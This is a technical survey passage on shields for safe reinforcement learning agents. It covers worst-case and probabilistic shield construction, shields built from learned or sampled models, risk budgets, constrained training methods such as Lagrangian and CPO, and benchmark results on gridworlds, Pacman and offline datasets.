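# How shields built from learned models perform on safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

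## How shields, learned models and constrained training work

Shielding is a method of keeping a reinforcement learning agent safe. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A shield runs alongside the agent and blocks or replaces an action when a model of the environment estimates that its risk is too high. The first shields for such agents used models written by human designers. Most environments have no such model, so researchers learn one from data, and all of the shield's decisions then depend on that learned model.

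Researchers test these shields on benchmarks ranging from small gridworlds to Atari games and simulated robots. They measure how often the agent breaks a safety rule and how much reward it collects. They usually compare shields with constrained optimization, which changes the agent's training rather than overriding individual actions, to keep its average rule-breaking below a limit.

### States, actions and the safety rule

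The standard mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, a probability for each state that could come next. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses an action in each state using its policy, which today is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it.

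Safety is specified as a separate rule. In the simplest case, the designer marks some states as unsafe, such as "the drone is inside a building", and an episode obeys the rule if it never reaches one. Rules about timing can be expressed the same way. If a valve has to stay open for at least three seconds, a small automaton added to the state can count the seconds, and closing the valve too early leads to a state marked unsafe.

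An agent that learns only from reward will break such rules, because exploring means trying actions whose consequences it can't yet predict. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) sort the remedies into three kinds: punishing unsafe actions through the reward, adding a separate cost function and constraining it, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime. They point out that punishment alone doesn't guarantee safety, even after the agent has stopped exploring.

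### Computing a shield from a finite model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted shields from the formal verification of hardware and software for use with learning agents. Their construction ignores probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent that can choose any possible outcome. The algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states.

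1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Mark as dangerous every state in which each of the agent's actions has at least one possible outcome in a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.
4. In each state that is still unmarked, allow exactly those actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked.

Game theorists call the set of unmarked states the winning region. In each of these states, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the region, whatever the environment does. The backward pass takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

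Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone on a grid, where a south-westerly wind may push the drone diagonally. In one empty cell next to a building, the drone can go north or east, and the wind can carry it into the wall either way. The algorithm therefore marks that cell as dangerous, and in later rounds it marks cells two and three steps from the wall, although an ordinary collision detector would flag none of these cells.

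Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between one and two litres flow in each second. Between zero and one litre flows out each second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at full inflow could add six litres if nothing flows out. The agent's task is to save energy, and the relation between water level and energy use is unknown. The shield can work without that relation because it uses an abstraction, a simplified model that keeps only what matters for safety, and the game for this tank has just 602 states.

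The method is practical only because of this simplification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) found that the safety-relevant fragments in their experiments were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full models.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield of this kind keeps the agent from ever breaking the rule, and that it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could turn that action into a violation. Both proofs assume that the real environment fits the abstraction. In the game used to construct the shield, the shield wins as soon as the environment does something the abstraction rules out, whatever happens afterwards, because it only has to work in environments that match its model. Every guarantee in this field likewise holds only relative to the model, so it doesn't cover hazards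 missing from the model or a camera that misreads the state.

### Blocking beforehand, replacing afterwards

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it with another if it is unsafe.

With pre-shielding, the learning algorithm still chooses the action, but it must be able to take a list of forbidden actions as input. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-learning, have versions that support this. A post-shield is easier to attach because it can overwrite the output of any policy, even one that has finished training.

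Overriding the agent's actions can mislead the agent about which actions are good. If the agent picks "left", the shield executes "right", and the resulting reward is credited to "left", the agent learns that "left" is a fine choice. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this acceptable as long as the shield stays on permanently. They also describe an alternative in which the agent is punished for the rejected action, so it learns to avoid that action without ever having caused the harm. Even then, the finished policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to remain active after training.

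Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge behind a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP, in which the agent learns. Könighofer and colleagues add the condition that the shield's corrections must stay fixed over time. A shield whose model keeps changing as data comes in does not meet this condition.

### Risk thresholds, and a four-step example

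Treating the environment as an opponent is often too strict. If a gust of wind or a failed sensor can always cause a crash, however improbably, the winning region may be empty, in which case no shield exists. Jansen and colleagues therefore take probabilities into account. Their shield compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action, and blocks the action if its risk exceeds a set multiple of the lowest risk. When the safest action carries no risk, that multiple is zero, so the shield blocks every action with any risk, as the original construction does.

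The more common version uses a fixed threshold and a look-ahead horizon of h steps. Write r(s, h) for the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is itself unsafe, and 0 for any other state when h = 0. The risk of taking action a in state s is then an average over the states that may follow:

q(s, a, h) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · r(s′, h − 1)

and r(s, h) is the smallest of these values over all actions. A computer fills in the table for h = 1, then h = 2, and so on. The shield allows action a if q(s, a, h) is at most a threshold ε. The horizon is finite for a good reason: over unlimited time, an event with even a tiny chance at every step becomes practically certain, and the shield would be back to forbidding almost everything.

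Könighofer and colleagues tried this on a drone in a grid with wind, with a horizon of 20 steps. At ε = 0, the drone learned to fly around the buildings. At ε = 3% and ε = 5%, it flew between them, a short distance from the walls, and it learned faster and received more reward than at ε = 0 or without a shield.

Some states may have no action below the threshold. In those states, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows the safest action and any others whose safety probability is within a small margin of the safest action's. Other designs switch to a backup policy, such as one that brakes or lands.

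The word "achievable" in the definition means that the calculation assumes the agent will behave as safely as it can after this one action, but nothing makes the agent do so. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an example of four consecutive steps. At each step the agent can take action A, which carries no risk, or action B, which has a 10% chance of leading to a bad state. The total probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps may not exceed 10%, so a policy that always takes B at one fixed step and A at the others exactly meets this limit.

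At the first step, the shield calculates that taking B and then only A carries a 10% risk, so it allows B. If the agent survives, the shield repeats the calculation at the second step without counting the risk already taken, gets 10% again, and allows B again. The same happens at the third and fourth steps. Although the shield makes no error at any single step, an agent that takes B every time survives all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Its total risk is therefore about 34%, more than three times what the rule permits. With twenty such steps, it would be 88%.

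A shield could avoid this problem by blocking B once the agent has used it, but Könighofer and colleagues object that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of risks it has already survived. The shield could instead always block B. That works here, but in other MDPs the same approach leaves states with no permitted action even though safe policies exist.

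Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can, in every MDP, both keep the risk within a set limit and leave alone every policy that already obeys it. For example, suppose a coin flip sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit is a 50% chance of death. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but under a policy that takes it in both, the agent always dies. The shield observes only the room the agent entered. If it permits the fatal action in both rooms, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that obeyed the limit. Such an MDP exists for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, so a designer has to give up either some safety or some of the agent's freedom.

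In a power-management benchmark with a 1% limit, Heck and colleagues measured a 47.9% failure probability for a reward-greedy agent behind one step-by-step shield, the same as with no shield. Shields that keep a running budget of risk can enforce a limit on total risk. Heck and colleagues built shields of this kind, and *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents another construction.

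### When the model comes from data

All of this requires knowing the transition probabilities, which a learned model replaces with estimates. Jansen and colleagues already estimated some of these probabilities from data. They watched how the opponents in an arena moved relative to the agent, counted the moves, and turned the counts into probabilities.

Brorholt and colleagues start from a similar count. They assume that the designer knows which states can follow which, but not how often, and they tally every observed transition while the agent trains. Dividing the tallies, with optional smoothing, gives a point estimate, which is a single best guess for each probability. Point estimates are easy to compute but unreliable when there is little data. If an action causes a crash one time in ten, there is about a 35% chance that ten tries will produce no crash, and the unsmoothed estimate of the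 risk will then be zero.

The alternative is to give every probability a range. Brorholt and colleagues derive one kind of range from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency can stray from the true one. They set the widths so that all the ranges together contain the true model with a chosen probability. The result is an interval MDP, the simplest kind of robust MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie in some set. A robust shield calculates with the worst model inside the ranges, and an optimistic shield with the best. In their example, an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the rule tolerates 20%, so the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield allows it.

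The ranges shrink only when the agent tries things, so a robust shield that starts by blocking nearly everything keeps the agent from collecting the data that would relax it. An optimistic shield lets the agent collect that data, but also lets it take risks that may turn out to be real. Any shield that learns its model during training has to balance these two problems, and the balance affects how many violations occur early on.

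Tallies work when there are few states. With camera images or continuous positions, no state recurs exactly, so researchers use other learned models: automata inferred from past runs, Gaussian processes that predict the next state with an error bar, or neural world models. A shield can sample possible futures from a neural world model and count how many end in an unsafe state. A learned automaton is finite, so the risk can still be calculated exactly. With Gaussian processes and neural world models, the risk generally has to be approximated, which adds error beyond the model's own.

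### Constrained training

Constrained optimization defines safety differently, as a limit on expected total cost. A constrained MDP is an MDP with a second signal, the cost, which the agent receives at each step like a reward but should keep low. The cost is typically 1 on a step that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The task is to maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where R(π) is the expected return of a policy π, C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a suite of simulated robot tasks, uses this framework. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) evaluates agents on the suite with a cost limit of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps.

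The limit applies to an average over episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, below the limit of 25, even though one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a strong guarantee, but it also covers only averages. With high probability, every policy that its method selects during training has an expected cost within the limit.

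The simplest way to train under a constraint is to subtract the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward, but the right weight is hard to find. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while staying inside a safe strip. With a weight of 1, the robot ignored the strip, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

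Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training. They maximize

R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

and after each round they raise λ if the measured cost was above the limit and lower it, never below zero, if the cost was under it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price of violating the constraint. The weakness during training follows directly from the update. If λ starts at zero, as it commonly does, violations are free at first, and the price goes up only after the agent has overspent. By the time λ is high enough, it may keep rising for a while and make the agent timid. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the resulting swing between violations and over-caution to this delay. Achiam and colleagues saw a spike of the same origin: their robot respected the limit until, around iteration 350, it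 learned how to run, and its cost shot up faster than λ could follow. Starting with a very high λ prevented violations in their simpler tasks and could cut the return substantially.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is designed to keep the cost of every intermediate policy near the limit, d. Each update looks for the policy with the best predicted return among those that are close to the current policy and have a predicted cost of at most d. The new policy must stay close because the predictions use data from the current policy and are reliable only near it. CPO recomputes the multiplier from scratch at every update, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind changes in cost. If an update produces a policy whose cost is above the limit, the next ordinary update can sometimes bring the cost back down. If no policy close enough to the current one is predicted to meet the limit, CPO takes a step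 aimed only at reducing cost.

The accompanying theorem bounds the expected cost after an update by

d + √(2δ) · γ · e / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the permitted step size, γ is the discount factor that weights later costs less, and e is the largest expected change in cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any state. At γ = 0.99 the last division multiplies the excess by 10,000, so the bound says little about actual numbers, and the working algorithm replaces the exact update with approximations. In the experiments of Achiam and colleagues CPO nevertheless held close to the limit, while the Lagrangian baseline wandered above and below it.

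Lagrangian methods and CPO did worse in newer tests. Tetteh and Fleming ran finished policies for 100 episodes each on a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a robot drives to goals past hazards. Two Lagrangian agents earned returns of about 25 with mean costs of 47 and 48, nearly twice the limit. CPO had a mean cost of 19 but a return of only 2.9, so it had more or less stopped doing the task, and its worst tenth of episodes still averaged a cost of 139. These figures are averages over three training runs per method, which are too few to rank the methods finely but enough to show that training an agent under a cost constraint does not guarantee that the finished agent will meet it.

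Constrained training differs most clearly from a shield when a violation is predicted. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a study of controllers that also choose when to act next, a runtime override replaces the action, which rules out violations of the predicted kind by construction. The Lagrangian agent in the same study only receives a penalty, and the violation still occurs. However, constrained training needs no model of the environment and no extra computation at runtime, and the policy itself learns to be cautious. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats the two methods as complements, with constrained training reducing the number of unsafe proposals that a runtime check has to catch. Achiam and colleagues added a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon to CPO's cost function, the same quantity a shield would use to block an action.

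### The measures

Benchmarks report safety and performance in a handful of ways.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cumulative training violations | The number of time steps during training at which the agent breaks the rule |
| Test violations per episode | The average number of such steps in an episode after training has ended |
| Episode cost | The sum of the cost signal over one episode |
| Probability of satisfying the rule | The share of episodes without a single violation |
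| Return | The total reward in an episode |

Episode cost equals the number of violations when the cost is 1 on a violating step and 0 on any other. Some navigation tasks add up several hazard signals, so a single step can have a cost above 1. *Safety Gym*, a robot benchmark that OpenAI released in 2019, measures agents by average return, average episode cost and average cost per step over the whole of training. Multiplying the average cost per step by the number of training steps gives the cumulative cost, which is comparable only between agents that trained for equally long.

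Two policies can have the same mean cost but very different probabilities of satisfying the safety rule. Suppose one policy commits 100 violations in ten of every hundred episodes and none in the rest, while another commits exactly ten in every episode. Both have a mean cost of 10, but the first satisfies the rule with probability 90% and the second with probability zero. The first is far better if the violations are collisions, where even one is too many. The second may be preferable if the violations cause slow wear on a joint, because it never commits 100 of them in a single episode.

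Safety figures also mean little without the return, since a robot that never moves commits no violations. For a shielded agent, test violations also depend on whether the experimenters left the shield on. A policy trained with a post-shield may have learned to rely on the shield's corrections, and without them it can be as unsafe as an agent that never had a shield.

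## Gridworlds and other small finite models

In a small gridworld, researchers can write down every transition probability exactly, so they can build one shield from the true model and another from sampled data. They can then measure how much the sampling increases violations and reduces return.

### A correct model: two drone gridworlds

Könighofer and colleagues used true models in two demonstrations. In both, a drone must deliver a package across a grid. It receives a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each collision, and a small penalty for each step. It learns with PPO and chooses only from the actions that a pre-shield allows.

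In the first grid, a second drone is flying. The shield permits only actions that are safe whatever move this drone makes, even if it tries to cause a collision. In five runs of 120,000 training steps each, the shielded agent never broke the rule. The agent without a shield kept colliding until it learned to stay clear of the other drone. Both agents ended with similar rewards, but the shielded agent got there much faster, because the hard part of this task is avoiding the second drone, which the shield does for it.

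The second grid is the windy one with buildings, where Könighofer and colleagues compared risk thresholds. In each cell, the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone in a direction specific to that cell. Training lasts 400,000 steps.

| Shield | Learned route | Training violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The shortest, through a narrow gap close to the walls | Most | Lower than at ε = 3% or 5% |
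| ε = 5% | Between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls | Fewer than without a shield | Higher than without a shield or at ε = 0 |
| ε = 3% | The same as at ε = 5% | Fewer than at ε = 5% | Higher than without a shield or at ε = 0 |
| ε = 0 | The long way around the buildings | Fewest | Lower than at ε = 3% or 5% |

A tolerant shield therefore improved both measures. The unshielded agent had to learn about the walls by hitting them, while the shields at 3% and 5% blocked the riskiest routes and left the useful gap open. But as in the four-step example, neither threshold limits the risk over a whole flight.

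### How a point estimate goes wrong

Suppose nobody knows the transition probabilities. Flying through a certain gap ends in a crash 10% of the time, and the shield allows a crash risk of up to 5%, so a shield built from the true model would block the action. Without that model, the designer tries the action 20 times in a simulator and uses the observed crash frequency as the estimate.

This shield allows the action if at most one of the 20 tries ended in a crash, since one in 20 is exactly 5%. The probability of that is

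0.9²⁰ + 20 · 0.1 · 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.39

so in about two datasets out of five, the shield permits an action with twice the tolerated risk. With 100 tries, the probability of this mistake falls to about 6%.

These errors accumulate over a whole environment. If a grid has ten such gaps, each sampled 20 times, the shield has a more than 99% chance of opening at least one. If the open gap is a shortcut, an agent learning to maximize reward will tend to find it. The look-ahead calculation makes the problem worse because it takes the lowest estimated risk among the actions at every state, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too low.

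Using a range avoids this mistake but can make the shield block safe actions. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability, runs from 0.1% to 24.9% at 95% confidence after one crash in 20 tries. After no crashes in 20 tries, it still reaches 16.8%. A robust shield uses the upper end, so it blocks the gap in both cases. It would allow the action only after 72 tries without a crash. For an action with a 10% risk, that happens in about one in 2,000 datasets. But it happens only 49% of the time for an action whose true risk is 1%, well within the tolerance, so the robust shield would still block that action about half the time.

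### Worst-case risk and a violation budget

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-step procedure that combines such ranges with a limit on the total risk of a run.

1. For every state and action, sample next states from a simulator and count them.
2. Turn the counts into Clopper–Pearson ranges, wide enough that all of them together contain the true model with 95% confidence. The result is a robust MDP.
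3. Compute the worst-case risk b(s) of every state s.
4. Compare b at the starting state with p, the highest permitted probability of breaking the rule. If b is larger than p, this dataset yields no shield.
5. Otherwise, give the agent a violation budget of p. Each time it acts, the budget has to cover the risk of the action and the budgets of the states that may follow.
6. Train the agent with PPO inside these limits.

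The worst-case risk is 1 for an unsafe state. For any other state it is

b(s) = minₐ max_P Σ P(s′) · b(s′)

where the maximum runs over all the probabilities that the ranges allow for action a. The agent picks the safest action, and an imagined opponent then picks the most harmful probabilities. Unlike the r(s, h) of a shield with a look-ahead horizon, b(s) covers the rest of the run, however long it lasts.

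Before each move, the agent assigns a risk budget v(s′) to every possible next state s′. Each budget must be at least b(s′), since no policy can guarantee less risk than that, and the worst-case average of the new budgets may not exceed the current one.

In the four-step example, action B has a 10% chance of leading to a bad state, and the limit is 10%. If the agent takes the harmless action A, it keeps its whole budget of 0.1. If it takes B, the bad state must receive a budget of 1 because the violation has happened. The branch without a violation gets a budget v, where 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · v ≤ 0.1, so v is zero and the agent has to take A from then on. If the agent instead tosses a coin between A and B, it uses only part of its budget and carries about 0.053 into the next step if no violation occurs. The total risk therefore stays within 10%, whereas a shield that repeats the same check at every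 step lets it reach 34%.

Könighofer and colleagues dislike that such shields still restrict an agent that took B and survived. Brorholt and colleagues chose a memoryless shield for their interval MDPs because it is easier to compute, and they accept that the agent may reach a state where the promised bound no longer holds.

Budgets also solve the problem in the coin-flip example of Heck and colleagues, in which a coin flip sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a fatal action. With a limit of 50%, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right one, or the reverse. Either plan is within the limit, and the shield rules out only their combination. This works because the agent has to choose how to divide the budget before the coin flip. An ordinary policy doesn't include that choice, so the agent has to do more under this shield than avoid a list of forbidden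 actions.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved, with the chosen confidence, that every policy that respects the budget under this shield meets the limit in the true environment, at any sample size that yields a shield. They also proved that, under some conditions, the best return behind the shield approaches the best return of any safe policy as the ranges shrink. This second result is weaker at finite sample sizes. Their bound on the remaining gap includes a waiting time that, in the general case, can grow exponentially with the number of states, so it is little help in predicting how much return will be lost with a given dataset.

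In the proofs, the agent can divide the budget freely among the possible next states. Their program simplifies this by adding the same margin to the worst-case risk of each state. In the coin-flip example, each room would get 0.5, so the agent could choose the fatal action with probability one half in either room but could not save the whole budget for one of them.

### Four shields on six environments

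The experiments compare four shields. One uses the true probabilities, and another uses point estimates. The other two use the robust MDP, one with a given list of possible transitions and one without. The first two shields use the construction from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which also limits total risk, so the comparison isolates the treatment of sampling error fairly well.

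| Environment | Task | Safety rule | Required probability | States in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Keep a 20-packet buffer from running empty | Use the fast download at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, alternative | The same | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 50% | 2,222 |
| Colour bomb | Reach coloured goals on a 15 × 15 grid, slipping on 10% of moves | Never enter a bomb cell | 50% | 225 |
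| Colour bomb, timed rule | The same | After entering a bomb cell, reach a medic cell within ten steps and stay there for one more | 99% | 4,950 |
| Pacman | Collect coins on a 7 × 10 map | Never meet the ghost | 95% | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pacman | The same, with 10% of moves going astray | Never meet the ghost | 50% | 4,624 |

The shield's model of Pacman is small because it leaves out the coins, which don't affect safety. With coins included, the 28 free cells would allow up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) coin arrangements for every arrangement of Pacman and the ghost.

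Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. At 20,000, the basic colour bomb grid, with 225 states and five actions, requires 22.5 million samples. These come from a simulator that can start in any state, including one next to a bomb, and the results exclude any violations during sampling. Collecting this data before training is an advantage over agents that start with no data.

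With point estimates, the shield often failed to reach the required probability at small and moderate sample sizes, even though the return was often high. In Pacman, for example, the agent collected its coins well but did not avoid the ghost as reliably as required. Some of that return may have come from risks that a correct shield would have blocked, so the high return isn't evidence that point estimates lose less performance.

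Both robust shields satisfied the rule with at least the required probability wherever they could be built. With few samples, they were far safer than necessary, which lowered the return. As the number of samples increased, the ranges narrowed, the shields permitted more actions, and the return came close to that of the shield with the true model.

In slippery Pacman, however, the smallest datasets gave no robust shield. The ranges were so wide that even the safest policy had a worst-case risk above the permitted 50%. Small errors per step are enough to cause this. If the ranges allow a 1% chance of capture at every step, the worst-case risk over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The point-estimate shield exists at these sample sizes, but this is not evidence that the data are sufficient.

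If the possible transitions are unknown, the method needs even more samples, because it has to divide its 5% chance of error among all conceivable transitions. The colour bomb grid has 225 · 225 · 5 = 253,125 of them. In the earlier example of a gap with a 5% tolerance, this would raise the number of crash-free tries needed from 72 to 315. The increase is modest because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions.

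The harder problem is that sampling cannot prove that a transition never happens. If a thousand tries show no crash, a crash could still have a probability of one in a million. The designer therefore has to supply a minimum probability for any transition that exists. The method can rule out unseen transitions once the ones it has seen leave less than that minimum unaccounted for. In the colour bomb grid, with a minimum of 2.5%, an action that always leads to the same cell needs 638 samples to pass this test. If the designer sets the minimum too high, the model can omit a rare but real hazard, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

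The measured satisfaction rates are fairly coarse. Each evaluation runs 15 episodes, and a policy that satisfies the rule 95% of the time has a 46% chance of finishing all 15 without a violation, so one evaluation can't show whether an agent meets the 99% rule of the timed colour bomb task. The published values average many evaluations during training and three random seeds, which reduces the noise but mixes early policies with late ones. The experiments are strong evidence that point estimates fail, because they failed often. For the robust shields, the proof is better evidence of safety than the measurements. The study didn't test an unshielded agent or a constrained-training method, so it doesn't show how much safer or less productive these shields are than those alternatives.

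### Learning from a fixed dataset

Many applications have no simulator that can sample every action, only records of what an earlier controller did. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from such records alone. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) added a shield to two existing offline methods.

Both methods try to improve on the baseline policy, the controller that collected the data. SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) copies the baseline wherever an action appears too rarely in the data, and optimizes the policy elsewhere. DUIPI subtracts a penalty from the value of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. "Safe" here means that the new policy probably earns at least about as much reward as the baseline, so if the baseline often drove into walls, SPIBB can copy that behaviour.

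Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to build an interval MDP from the records. For each action, they compute the worst-case probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. The shield removes every action whose worst-case probability of failure is above a threshold. It also removes those actions from the baseline policy and spreads their probability evenly over the remaining actions, so copying the baseline no longer reintroduces them. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows those closest to it.

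They tested this on four benchmarks:

- randomly generated MDPs with 50 states, five of them traps;
- Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall;
- Frozen Lake, an 8 × 8 grid with slippery ice and holes;
- a simplified Pacman with two ghosts and 117,649 states.

The shield tolerated a 20% probability of failure in the first three environments and 1% in Pacman. Each experiment ran 1,000 times, with a new dataset each time, and the results are the average return and the average of the worst ten runs.

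With small datasets, the shielded methods consistently had a higher average return than the unshielded ones, and generally did better in the worst runs too. With large datasets, the two mostly performed equally well. The difference was greatest in Pacman, where the average return of the worst ten shielded runs was higher than the average of all 1,000 unshielded runs at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, shielded policies learned from small datasets earned just above zero. They avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. The unshielded policies also failed to reach the goal, and they took unsafe actions.

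The two parts of the shielded method need very different amounts of data. On Frozen Lake, SPIBB starts to optimize an action once the records contain it four times. Hoeffding's margin for a transition probability after N observations is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

where δ is the permitted chance of error for that transition. Frozen Lake has about 64 · 4 · 3 = 768 transitions, and the whole model may be wrong with a probability of 10%, so δ is about 0.00013. After four observations, the margin is larger than 1, which means that the range covers practically every possible probability. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 480 observations. For rarely tried actions, the shield's decision therefore depends less on the counts than on the list of possible transitions, which the designer has to supply along with the unsafe states. The unshielded methods don't use this information in the same way, and part of the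 improvement on small datasets probably comes from it.

In some benchmarks, the return of the shielded baseline policy declined as the data grew. Galesloot and colleagues attribute this to the fixed threshold. Wide ranges act as an extra safety margin, and as they narrow with more data, the shield allows more actions. A threshold tuned on a small dataset would therefore need retuning on a larger one.

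Galesloot and colleagues do not count violations but treat a negative average return as a sign that a policy can reach unsafe states, since only those states carry a negative reward in these benchmarks. The shielded methods kept a positive average return in three of the four benchmarks. Their average started slightly below zero on the random MDPs, where almost every route carries some risk of a trap. A positive average is weaker evidence of safety, because a policy can sometimes reach unsafe states and still earn one. If the goal were worth 1 and a hole −1, a policy that reached the goal in nine episodes out of ten and fell into a hole in the other would average 0.8.

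The safety guarantee doesn't need unlimited data. With 90% confidence, every action that passes the threshold also meets it in the true environment, provided that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. However, this shield doesn't track past risk, so the guarantee covers each decision separately and not the whole run. A tight guarantee about return is harder to obtain because it requires an impractical number of observations of every action.

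### Shields from learned automata

All these methods assume that the designer can at least list the states. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried to do without that list. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, they infer an automaton from the agent's own runs while it trains, and rebuild the shield as the automaton improves.

The method uses a variant of an algorithm called RPNI, which first stores all the runs in a tree where each point is one history of actions and responses. RPNI then merges two points if no recorded run contradicts the assumption that they are the same state. Merging lets the shield prevent accidents that have not happened yet. Suppose a taxi hit a barrier when it made a certain move after one sequence of moves. If a second sequence leads to a point that was merged with the one just before the crash, the shield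 blocks that move there too. The merged tree is an automaton, and the method computes the shield from it by solving the game of Alshiekh and colleagues.

With little data, RPNI merges points that only look alike, and the resulting shield blocks harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore allow a merge only if the records contain a long enough sequence that continues from both points. They also mark the outcome of every untried action as safe, so the shield can't prevent an accident until the agent has experienced it or one the algorithm treats as equivalent.

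Waga and colleagues compared dynamic shielding with using no shield and with safe padding, an earlier method that learns an MDP over the agent's observations without merging them. They trained 30 controllers per method on each of seven tasks. Dynamic shielding had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on every task. On a simulated car-racing task, it had about 77% fewer such episodes than no shield and about 70% fewer than safe padding. On a 5 × 5 grid with a second, randomly moving robot, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, about 20%.

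These are counts of episodes within a fixed number of training steps. A shield that prevents crashes makes episodes longer, so fewer fit into those steps, which alone can lower the count. Waga and colleagues also plotted undesired episodes against the total number of episodes, and the shield had a similar advantage there.

After training, they ran each method's best controllers for 30 episodes. The table gives the mean reward, with the share of episodes free of undesired behaviour in brackets.

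| Task | No shield | Safe padding | Dynamic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 918.89 (100%) | 919.81 (100%) | 921.81 (100%) |
| Grid with a second robot | 0.37 (80%) | 0.46 (85%) | 0.07 (73%) |
| Cliff walk | −69.13 (100%) | −66.00 (100%) | −65.93 (100%) |
| Taxi | −147.61 (57%) | −139.62 (67%) | −92.93 (100%) |
| Self-driving car | 28.83 (100%) | 28.86 (100%) | 29.81 (100%) |
| Sidewalk robot | 0.93 (93%) | 0.90 (89%) | 0.67 (89%) |
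| Car racing | 375.53 (100%) | 509.25 (100%) | 622.07 (100%) |

The dynamic shield had the highest reward on five tasks and the lowest on the other two. Its clearest success was Taxi, where it had no undesired episodes and a much higher reward. On the grid with a second robot, it reduced accidents during training but was the worst of the three on both measures. Waga and colleagues suspect that the automaton generalized too far and blocked useful exploration.

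The method also depends on more human input than the term "black-box" implies. It assumes that the agent's action and the environment's response fully determine the next state. Waga and colleagues therefore removed any randomness that the shield could not observe, for instance by using the same race track every time. For the tasks with camera images, they wrote rules that turn the colours of certain pixels into statements such as "the road curves to the left". Rebuilding the shield also takes time. Training and testing the self-driving car took about 14 minutes without a shield and 2 hours 48 minutes with one.

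This approach guarantees safety only in the limit. RPNI recovers a correct model once the data include a certain set of informative runs, but the shield may prevent the agent from ever producing them. Waga and colleagues argue that the data will eventually be sufficient to model the actions the shield still permits, if the agent keeps trying each of them and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. They give no bound on the number of safety violations before then, and there were thousands in the robot grid.

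*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) drops the requirement that outcomes be deterministic. Its method learns an MDP from the agent's traces, and because an MDP includes probabilities, the method suits gridworlds in which the agent can slip. It starts with an unknown environment and alternates between learning a model and building a shield, so early shields again depend on what the agent has already explored.

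### A learned model that only chooses among safe actions

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses the learned model only to choose which safe action is best for the task, not to check safety. It assumes that the designer provides a safety controller that specifies the permitted actions in every state.

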